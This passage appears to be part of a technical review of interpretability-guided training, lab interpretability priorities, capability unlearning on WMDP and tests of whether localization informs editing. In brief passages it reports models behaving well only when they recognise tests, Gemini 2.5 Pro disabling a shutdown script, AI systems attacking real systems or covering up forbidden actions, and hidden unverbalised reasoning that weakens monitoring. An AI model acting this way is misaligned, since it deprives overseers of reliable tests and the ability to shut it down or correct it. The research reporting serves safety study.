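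*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) found a milder failure in Octo-Base, a model that controls robots. Some of the model's sparse-autoencoder features were associated with successful attempts at a task. The researchers had the model propose several movements and chose the ones that scored highest on those features. The chosen movements scored well above random choices, but the robot didn't succeed more often. Nobody had retrained the model, so it couldn't have learned to evade anything. The features were correlated with success but didn't cause it, much as unit 314 was correlated with windows in the kitchen pictures.

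These results don't contradict Goodfire's, because the signals, models and training set-ups all differ. But they mean that a probe's accuracy before training is a poor guide to what will happen once the probe becomes a training target. A developer has to check the behaviour itself independently, as the Countdown program does for arithmetic. Such checks are hardest for the behaviours where probes are most attractive as a reward, because developers could directly reward a behaviour that was easy to check.

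The other proposal is to keep some interpretability tools out of training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested using interpretability as a "test set" for models, which only works if training hasn't used the same tools. Goodfire suggests training with tools that take little compute to run, such as sparse autoencoders, and reserving slow and thorough ones for the final test before release, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals at length.

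Whether this works depends on how different the two sets of tools are. If training moves a concept into a form that sparse autoencoders can't detect, another tool built on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts will probably miss it too. Goodfire acknowledges this limit, calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical for now, and says they would need extensive testing before being used on a frontier model.

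The dispute also applies more to some uses of internal signals than to others. Screening data with a persona vector and preventative steering don't reward the model for a low score, so neither trains it to defeat the detector. Both do change what the model learns, so a careful developer would still check afterwards that the vector tracks the trait.

### What the large laboratories use it for

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team would instead work on specific safety problems and measure progress with concrete tasks.

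Their main example is Anthropic's usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it did. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this "evaluation awareness", the rate rose to roughly 8%. The original 0% was clearly misleading, but the 8% is only a rough estimate of how the model would behave outside a test, because the steering removed only part of the awareness and may have changed other things as well.

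This was an edit, and its purpose was diagnosis. The researchers changed the activations to get a more informative test result.

Sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate method, did no better than plain steering at suppressing evaluation awareness. Nanda (2025) uses this comparison in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for judging methods by what they achieve on such tasks. Nanda and colleagues had also hoped that classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but mostly found that they didn't. Results on unlearning were similarly poor. These findings are a setback for editing models feature by feature, and the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, though it still considers them good for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

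Sometimes the team did not need interpretability. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a set of maths problems and disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished them. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

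Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) says the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of its priorities are monitoring models for misaligned thinking that they don't put into words, and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

The first priority comes from a change in the models. Developers have relied heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The second priority comes from incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real computer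 systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions they had taken. Investigators wanted to know what was happening inside the model when it acted.

One of Anthropic's newer tools for this kind of work describes a model's activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and a second copy to reconstruct the vector from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more of the vector's information the description must contain. The description could still be misleading because the training doesn't directly reward accuracy, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model's activations indicated that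 it was being tested but its text didn't mention this.

Judging by these statements, the two laboratories mainly want interpretability for monitoring and diagnosis. Steering appears mostly as a way to run better tests. The closest either laboratory comes to editing is Anthropic's wish to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment, which persona vectors do when they screen data. The plan to shape training with interpretability comes mostly from Goodfire. The laboratories' priorities also make a mistake in that plan more serious. If written reasoning is becoming less informative, developers will depend more on detectors that read activations, and a training method that ruins those detectors would leave them with little else to check.

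## Limiting a dangerous capability

The usual safeguard against misuse is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed removing that knowledge, so that a user who gets past the refusals still can't get a useful answer.

This matters most for open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after people found that an April 2025 update had made it excessively sycophantic. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download over 3 million times a month. Users have also fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Enough fine-tuning can also restore removed knowledge,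 so the realistic aim is to make restoring it take a lot of fine-tuning.

### Measuring what goes and what stays

Researchers judge the removal of a capability by how poorly the model then performs on what it should forget and how well it performs on everything else. They need both measures because a model that outputs nonsense would pass the first, and an unedited model would pass the second.

To measure the first quantity, Li and colleagues built WMDP, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions divided into WMDP-Bio, WMDP-Cyber and WMDP-Chem. Publishing the most dangerous knowledge would spread it, so experts wrote questions about closely related knowledge and removed any that seemed sensitive. They kept 122 of the removed WMDP-Bio questions as a private set. Models scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public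 set is a reasonable stand-in for the more sensitive knowledge. A high score doesn't show that a model could help with an attack, because the model may be unable to put the facts together.

They measured the second quantity mainly with MMLU, the general knowledge test that Anthropic used to check the side effects of steering. Both tests have four answer choices per question, so guessing scores 25%.

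### Editing after training

Li and colleagues' method, CUT, starts from steering. For each of a list of keywords, they told the model in one prompt that it was a novice and in another that it was an expert, then subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones. Adding the resulting vector h while the model runs would push it towards the novice on every subject. CUT instead trains the weights so that the shift happens only on hazardous text:

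forget loss = ‖new activation on hazardous text − (original activation + c·h)‖²

retain loss = ‖new activation on ordinary text − original activation‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here c sets the size of the shift, and α sets how much the training protects ordinary text. Later papers call the method RMU, for representation misdirection for unlearning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a version in which the target is a random vector. This version scrambles what the model computes from hazardous text instead of training it to imitate a novice.

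Here are the 2024 results, as percentages of correct answers. SCRUB is an earlier unlearning method.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, unedited | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr 7B after SCRUB | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 |
| Zephyr 7B after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi 34B, unedited | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi 34B after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

CUT brought both WMDP scores close to guessing and lowered MMLU scores by only 1.5 to 3.9 points on average. But Zephyr's scores dropped sharply on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which are closely related to the knowledge being removed, though it kept most of its college biology and college computer science. The ordinary text in the retain loss came from Wikipedia and gave little information about which related knowledge to protect. Li and colleagues had collected more closely related texts for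 this purpose, but found that CUT worked better without them, because training on similar material can bring back what the model should forget. They left WMDP-Chem out of the unlearning because they weren't sure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

They also checked whether the knowledge was still there in some hidden form. Linear probes on the edited models' activations did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for a jailbreak got the answers out of the original Yi 34B in under 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the edited model after 2,500. (This was one prompt from each of two subjects.)

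Neither test is conclusive. A linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear one would find, as the work on concept erasure showed. The 25% baseline may also be too low for a model that knows nothing about the subject but is good at taking tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so such a model might score well above 29%. The low score and the gibberish together suggest that CUT makes a model malfunction on the subject without necessarily making it ignorant. Later work found that a little further training quickly restores the knowledge.

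CUT alters a model's representations without relying on any finding about where the knowledge is. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that its weight changes are not interpretable. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises such methods for disturbing activations without regard to the features in them.

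### Choosing the location before training

The editing methods so far search a trained model for the right place to change it. The search can easily miss something, as it did with the tree units. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Gradient Routing* that such misses may be why models relearn a concept so quickly after researchers prune the parts that seem to hold it.

In gradient routing, the developer picks a part of the network before training, makes the dangerous knowledge accumulate there during training, and deletes that part at the end. The developer doesn't have to find the knowledge after training, as is usual, but does have to check whether some of it also ended up elsewhere.

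The tool for this is a mask, a set of numbers that multiply the gradients during training. A 1 lets a weight learn from the current text, and a 0 prevents it from learning. For example, suppose a toy network adds the outputs of two units, K (to keep) and D (to delete). Each unit has one weight for ordinary text and one for hazardous text. All four weights start at 0, and the correct output is always 1.

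In ordinary training, K and D receive the same gradients, so all the weights rise to 0.5. Deleting D then leaves an output of 0.5 on both kinds of text, so the model keeps half of the hazardous knowledge and loses half of the useful knowledge.

When the mask is added, both units still contribute to the output on hazardous text, but it multiplies K's gradient by 0, so D's hazardous weight has to rise to 1 by itself. On ordinary text the developer switches D off, so K's ordinary weight has to rise to 1 by itself. Deleting D then leaves an output of 1 on ordinary text and 0 on hazardous text.

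This is a miniature of selective gradient masking (SGTM), a version of gradient routing from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. SGTM treats text that nobody has confidently labelled as a separate case:

| Training text | Units that contribute to the output | Units that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | K and D | D |
| Labelled ordinary | K | K |
| Unlabelled | K and D | K and D |

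The last row shows that hazardous text without a label can update K. But if such a text arrives after D has learned, the output is already 1, so there is no error to correct and K's hazardous weight stays at 0. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. It is only partial, since a text that arrived before D had learned would have trained both units.

The first test of routing used a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraws them. Routing assigned the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the other 16. A separate decoder that received only the second 16 numbers could redraw 5–9, but produced nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. This split doesn't happen by default, since a network trained normally on half of the digits can still encode the other half well enough to redraw them.

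In one language model, researchers routed only the word "California" to a single entry of the activation vector, but related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that entry. In a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion weights, they routed 20 words related to WMDP-Bio to a small region and then deleted it. The deletion at first damaged the whole model, raising its prediction error by 1.69 on WMDP-Bio text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After brief training on ordinary text to repair the damage, and a brief attempt to restore the deleted knowledge, the increases were 0.18 on WMDP-Bio text and 0.03 on web text, so the routing had worked.

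SGTM causes less damage than the earlier method from Cloud and colleagues, which blocked gradients at the activations and so also disrupted learning in earlier parts of the network. SGTM computes all the gradients and then zeroes the ones for weights that shouldn't learn. Shilov and colleagues tested it by training a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

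The table shows the compute penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would need to predict the same text equally well. A high penalty is good in the first row and bad in the others.

| Test text | SGTM | Biology filter | Wider filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge, and its damage to neighbouring subjects was between that of the two filters. The filters have negative penalties because all the models were trained for the same number of steps, which gave the filtered ones more general text.

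SGTM's advantage is clearer when labels are missing. In a test on children's stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove a model's knowledge of Spanish but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. With a filter, the model would have trained on all 144 million. SGTM also let less Spanish through as they increased the model from 8 to 64 million weights.

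These are tiny models by current standards. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, went up to 5 billion weights with a related method called GRAM, which adds a small removable module to each layer for each restricted subject. At every size, GRAM stayed close to a model trained on filtered data. When they hid half of the labels from an 800-million-weight model, its performance on the removed subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. (Even 60% isn't as bad as it sounds, because much of predicting a specialised text is just knowing the language.)

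When the labels were complete, though, a simpler method did about as well. Roland and colleagues trained a base model without the restricted subjects, then trained a detachable low-rank adapter (LoRA) for each subject. GRAM's advantages were that it tolerated missing labels and that several modules worked well together, whereas combining adapters usually made the model worse. The researchers don't know how either method would fare under the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

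### Leaving the text out

A developer can also avoid the problem by leaving the dangerous text out of the training data. This doesn't require knowing where the model stores information, so it is a useful baseline for judging whether more elaborate methods are worth the extra effort.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of keywords. More than 90% of the documents passed this step without further review, and a small classifier reviewed the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the keyword search flagged, about 8% of the main training set.

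The filtered models scored at chance on a version of WMDP-Bio that tests each answer separately, so that the model can't compare the options. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and the filtered models withstood far larger amounts of hostile fine-tuning than models protected after training. But when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness. Circuit breaking, which scrambles activations after training much as RMU does, stopped models from using the passage, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. No combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage at once.

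Removing whole documents from training data can discard harmless text, because a dangerous sentence can appear in a harmless article. Rathi and Radford instead filtered single tokens, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for a dangerous capability and biology as the related knowledge to keep. For the same loss of medical ability, their models kept more biology than models trained with document filtering. At 1.8 billion weights, the token-filtered model was as bad at medical text as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

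Rathi and Radford used interpretability to help make this filter. To label individual tokens, they found about 600 medical features in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B and marked the tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, along with some neighbouring tokens. They then trained a small classifier on these labels. The features were not essential, since labelling whole sentences or documents with a language model instead worked almost as well.

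Filtering medical tokens out of a model's training data did not stop it from learning to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the filtered model refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it rarely refused anything else. So a developer can limit both what a model knows and what it will answer.

Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, and conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or tendencies such as toxicity. Comparisons are difficult because companies rarely publish how much data they removed.

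### Which method suits which developer

| | Editing after training (CUT/RMU) | Planned placement (SGTM, GRAM) | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | A short fine-tuning run | About 5% for SGTM on general text; one training run can serve several versions | Under 1% for the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, but a new training run for every version |
| Neighbouring knowledge | Large losses in the closest subjects | Moderate losses | Small or large, depending on how widely the filter cuts |
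| Mislabelled text | Needs only a sample of hazardous text, but weakens if much of it is unlabelled | Tolerates many missing labels | The model learns from whatever the filter misses |
| Who can apply it | Anyone with the weights | Mostly whoever trains the model from scratch | Whoever trains the model from scratch |

The results favour filtering for a developer who has good labels and needs only one version of a model. Filtering is simpler than planned placement and has passed tests on larger models. However, good labels are hard to get. Shilov and colleagues report that a classifier from *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98% of its targets only at a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective, although a more aggressive filter could compensate, with some loss of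 useful knowledge.

Planned placement is more attractive when labels are incomplete, or when a developer wants both a full and a restricted version. Roland and colleagues compared five versions of a model, which required five training runs with filtering but only one with GRAM. Planned placement can weaken the full version, though. With SGTM's strictest masking, the Wikipedia model learned biology inefficiently, with an 85% compute penalty even before the deletion. Looser masking greatly reduced this penalty and still allowed strong forgetting afterwards.

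None of the methods can cleanly separate abilities that depend on the same knowledge. Filtering and planned placement also require the developer to know before training which subjects will be dangerous. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a method that relaxes this requirement a little by routing what a finished model learns later into adapters, and reports tests on models with up to 32 billion weights. But the original weights stay frozen, so the model's existing knowledge stays where it was. If the developer discovers a danger only after training, they have to edit the model or train a new one.

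## Testing whether the finding is what made the edit work

A successful edit doesn't prove that the researchers found the right place to make it. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to identify the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, edited one of them, and got the model to say that the Space Needle was in Paris. But the same edit might have worked in other layers too, in which case the tracing contributed little to the result.

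One check is to make the same edit elsewhere in the model and see whether it has the same effect. The glitch repair in *GAN Dissection* passed, because zeroing random units instead didn't improve the pictures. Since 2023, several groups have run similar checks on language models, with less favourable results.

It helps to separate three claims:

- The edit works: the model's behaviour changes as intended.
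- The location is right: the edit works better there than in comparable places.
- The theory of storage is right: the unedited model really does keep the knowledge, or produce the behaviour, at that location.

An edit can work at a location that isn't special, and a theory about where a model stores a fact can be true even if another location is better for changing that fact.

### Does tracing help to choose a layer?

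Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the right answer's probability came back when they restored the MLP outputs around a given layer, as in causal tracing. They also used ROME to insert a false answer at that layer and scored the edit:

rewrite score = (new answer's probability after the edit − its probability before) / (1 − its probability before)

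If an edit raises the probability from 2% to 90%, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

If ROME works because it edits where the model stores the fact, the score should rise with the tracing effect. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. For many facts, tracing gave large effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, but edits within that range still worked.

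Hase and colleagues then tried to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME averaged above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain among the other layers, and the 94.7% presumably reflects mostly the last layer's poor results. But they reached the same conclusion when they scored edits on reworded prompts and on neighbouring facts. It also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and for another way of localizing facts, which zeroes activations instead of restoring them.

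Causal tracing may be more useful for other kinds of edit. "Does Localization Inform Editing?" tests this on five versions of the editing problem, using prompts such as "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

| Version | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a false answer, "Sweden", more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the university's name |
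| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely while noise hides the university's name |

Fact forcing has no practical use, but it is the closest match to causal tracing, which also tries to recover the right answer from a noisy input. Hase and colleagues tested each version with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of limited fine-tuning. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, and tracing results never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most clearly related to edit success in fact forcing with fine-tuning, where it added about 3 points. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

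Their suggested explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. This is plausible because every layer adds to the same running vector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the middle layers add 5 to the score for "Seattle". An edit to a different layer can add 12 to the score for "Paris", and the last layer receives only the total. However, the explanation doesn't account for why swapping layers badly damages a model, which suggests that the layer at which information enters the vector should matter.

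Tracing did help in choosing which token to edit. It drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better, on average, than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information during a run but doesn't show where to intervene to change that information. Their results therefore count against using tracing to choose a layer but don't refute the theory that middle MLPs retrieve facts.

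### Random heads that work as well as chosen ones

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ran a similar check on steering. They used Alpaca-7B, whose attention layers contain 1,024 heads, small units that each carry information between positions in the text. An existing method for making such models more truthful trains a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones. It then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and adds a steering vector to each.

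Wang and Veitch scored the model's answers by multiplying truthfulness by informativeness, so the model couldn't do well just by declining to answer. They compared the 16 selected heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads. Steering the selected heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect. From this comparison alone, one would conclude that the selected heads are special.

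But the comparison may have been biased against the random heads, because the method uses the same activations to select a head and to compute its steering vector. If a head's activations barely distinguish true answers from false ones, the difference between its average activations for each is mostly noise, and so is the steering vector computed from it. The random heads may have failed because their vectors were bad, even if the heads could have controlled truthfulness.

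Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find a good edit for each set of heads. They trained the model to favour a true answer over a false answer to the same question, changing only the outputs of the heads in the set. The 16 selected heads now did about as well as training without any restriction on heads, but the random sets often did just as well. Next they tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that matched unrestricted training on their own, even though none of the five had an accurate probe.

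Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit alone is little or no evidence that the model encodes the behaviour at the edited location. Training can presumably make a head produce truthful answers even if the head had nothing to do with truthfulness before.

Their experiment covers only one behaviour in one model, and location did matter to some extent, since the other 19 single heads didn't do as well. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probability the model assigns to a given answer rather than what it writes. These heads may therefore be somehow connected to what the model knows, although Wang and Veitch caution that this isn't rigorous evidence.

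### Circuits that move during training

Many methods find the components that matter for a task and fine-tune only those. This assumes that the same components matter before and after training. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

During fine-tuning, they repeatedly extracted the model's circuit for each task, meaning the smallest set of components and connections that reproduces its behaviour on that task. They added up the changes in each connection's causal effect. The attention parts of the circuits changed much more than the MLP parts, even for a task about gender that the model performed with more than 85% accuracy before fine-tuning.

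They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve its performance on general science questions. One version trained only the 800 components in the circuit, another trained 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLPs, and a third trained everything. Both restricted versions did better than the third, but the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random components. So the benefit seems to have come from training fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

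To check that movement was the cause, Chen and colleagues first trained the whole model, extracted the resulting circuit, and then trained only those components in the original model. This did much better on arithmetic. But it requires a complete training run to identify the components, so it is mainly useful as support for the explanation.

Localization may look more useful for facts because MLPs, which probably hold much of a model's factual knowledge, change less. Chen and colleagues tested this by making a model unlearn either the biology in WMDP-Bio or induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. Induction depends mostly on attention. Each cell gives the error rate on what the model should forget, followed by its accuracy on the science questions, and higher is better for both.

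| Components trained | WMDP-Bio | Induction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% / 46.7% | 87.3% / 32.4% |
| Random selection | 71.6% / 44.1% | 95.2% / 35.9% |
| Circuit | 73.6% / 45.7% | 95.5% / 36.7% |

The circuit beat the random selection by about 2 points on both measures for biology, and by less than 1 point for induction. This fits the explanation, but such a small difference is weak support for a general rule about knowledge and skills.

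Chen and colleagues say that localization methods have benefited from an "illusion of effectiveness" because researchers mostly test them on facts. That seems a bit harsh. If circuits for facts stay in the same place, someone who only wants to edit facts has a legitimate reason to use these methods. The bigger problem for that person is that the methods beat choosing at random by only two points.

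### Editing where the model looks a fact up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) defend localization by arguing that causal tracing selects components by the wrong criterion, the size of their effect on the output. Some of those components only turn a fact the model has already retrieved into an answer. If an edit changes them but not the ones that retrieve the fact, the model may still give the old answer when the question is worded differently.

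Guo and colleagues studied facts about which sports athletes play. Early MLP layers, called lookup layers, add information about the sport to the vector at the athlete's name, and later components carry it to the answer. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations and noted where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. This happened in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma 7B and layers 2 to 8 of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B.

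They then trained different parts of the models to forget which athletes play basketball while keeping the facts about athletes in other sports. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten facts, asked in the original wording and as multiple-choice questions, where lower is better. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, where higher is better.

| Part trained | Original wording | Multiple choice | MMLU |
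|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Components from causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Training the components identified by causal tracing mostly removed the answers in the original wording, but the models still answered 84.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Training the lookup layers removed the answers in both formats and lowered MMLU scores slightly less than training the whole model did.

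Training random components barely removed anything. This suggests that location matters a great deal, but as in the truthfulness experiment, the random components may have failed partly because they received a worse edit. Guo and colleagues noticed that the best learning rate depended strongly on which part they trained, yet they tuned it only for causal tracing, the lookup layers and the whole model. For random components, they reused the settings from causal tracing.

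In another test, researchers edited models to give the wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes, retrained them on the correct sports for half of these athletes, and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the correct sports for the other half when the edits had been made to the components identified by causal tracing, but only about 20% when they had been made to the lookup layers. In an appendix, editing random components or the whole model was competitive with editing the lookup layers. So the test shows that the components identified by causal tracing were a bad place to edit, but not that the lookup layers are an especially good one.

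The best evidence for the lookup theory comes from probes on the edited models' activations. After edits to components chosen by methods like causal tracing, probes on the early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly. The probes were least accurate after edits to the lookup layers, although in Gemma 2 9B some simpler baselines reduced accuracy about as much.

### Planting knowledge in known weights

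In all these experiments, nobody knew for certain where the model had stored the knowledge. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identified vectors in the weights of two open models that appeared to encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, while ablating them removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attacks. This suggests that location matters, but the researchers had to find the vectors first, and they could have misidentified them. Two other groups avoided this problem by deciding in advance which weights would learn the information.

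Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, used 4,000 question-answer pairs about fictional authors. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 90% of the pairs. An MLP produces its output by combining the vectors in its second matrix, called value vectors. The researchers picked a random 10% of these vectors and trained only them on the remaining pairs, so that whatever the model learned from those pairs had to be in the chosen vectors.

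Next they tried to make the model forget those questions, either by changing the vectors that had learned them or by changing a different random 10% of the vectors. They measured how much other knowledge the model kept at each level of forgetting. They made 16 comparisons, covering four unlearning methods, two models and two ways of scoring the trade-off. None showed a significant advantage for the correct vectors (every p-value was above 0.3), and the random vectors sometimes did slightly better.

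One possible explanation is that ordinary unlearning trains only the model's final output, which puts little pressure on the model to restore the original vectors. Lee and colleagues therefore trained every MLP to match its outputs in the model that had never seen the questions. Changing the random vectors achieved this about as well as changing the correct ones. They conclude that making a model forget something may not require changing any particular set of weights.

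The strongest evidence for the other side comes from Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*. They planted made-up personal data, such as email addresses and phone numbers, in models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They divided 1,200 fictional people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights available for this. Text about a person could update only the weights assigned to that person's group, much as in planned placement, while ordinary text could update all the weights. The task was to make the models forget people from three groups and remember people from the other three.

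They then scored how accurately each unlearning method changed the weights that held the unwanted data. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a random planted weight ranks above a random other weight when weights are ranked by, for instance, how much they changed. If two planted weights change by 5 and 2, and two other weights change by 3 and 1, the score is 0.75, because the planted weight changed more in three of the four possible pairs (5 against 3, 5 against 1, and 2 against 1). A method that ignores where the data is stored scores 0.5. The researchers tried several ways of ranking the weights, including by whether a change reversed what the weight had learned, and reported each method's best result.

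Here are the results for email addresses in the smaller model. The middle columns show how much of the correct answers the model still produced. This should be low for data the model was meant to forget and high for data it was meant to keep.

| Method | Data to forget | Data to keep | Location score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | 0.515 |
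| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100.0% | 0.915 |

MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to change, and SimNPO trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. Boglioni and colleagues specified exactly which weights OracleGrad, a simple unlearning method, should change, so its high location score is expected and its performance is more informative. In the 7-billion-weight model, OracleGrad lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 1.5 points, while SimNPO lowered it by 25 to 31.

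Boglioni and colleagues also trained the edited models on other people's personal data, then asked them up to 200 times for each person's deleted information. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO resisted recovery equally well for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. OracleGrad also wasn't always the best at forgetting before this retraining. In the smaller model, it still produced 6.3% of the phone numbers' tokens, compared with 1.5% for MemFlex.

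The scores near 0.5 are weaker evidence against these methods than they seem. The planted weights were scattered at random, and a method like AlphaEdit changes whole matrices, so it cannot pick out individual weights within them. A method might do better on knowledge stored in a more organised way.

Boglioni and colleagues don't report what happens when OracleGrad changes the same number of random weights, so its advantage could come partly from changing fewer weights, as in the arithmetic experiment, or from using a different training objective. The design also helps OracleGrad preserve knowledge, because the data to keep was stored in separate weights that it couldn't change.

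Lee and colleagues compared the correct location with random ones and found no benefit from editing the correct one, but they didn't test whether the knowledge would come back. Both results could be right. An edit elsewhere might override the unwanted answer just as effectively but leave the original weights intact, so that a little training brings the answer back. Testing this would require planting knowledge in a model, applying the same unlearning method to the weights that store it and to random weights, and then trying to recover it. The retraining test on athletes is the closest so far. Edits to random components held up well in that test, which is a reason to doubt this explanation, but nobody knew where those models had stored the facts.

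### Controls for a localization claim

How many of these checks a group needs depends on what it wants to claim. If it only wants a better-behaved model, the relevant comparison is with plain fine-tuning. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) made this comparison for AI agents that had failed at tasks. On a Qwen model, the localized edit trained 3.3 million weights and got a "burden" score of 0.225, where lower is better. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same corrections trained 15 million weights and scored 0.205, but did more damage elsewhere. The localized edit's smaller side effects may justify its slightly worse score, but the comparison can't show whether the location was right, since training 3.3 million weights in another part of the model might have worked equally well.

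To claim that the location is right, researchers should repeat the edit at several random locations with the same number and type of components, and compare results for individual facts as well as averages. Meng and colleagues compared average tracing effects with average editing success across layers, and the lack of any relationship became clear only when Hase and colleagues looked at individual facts.

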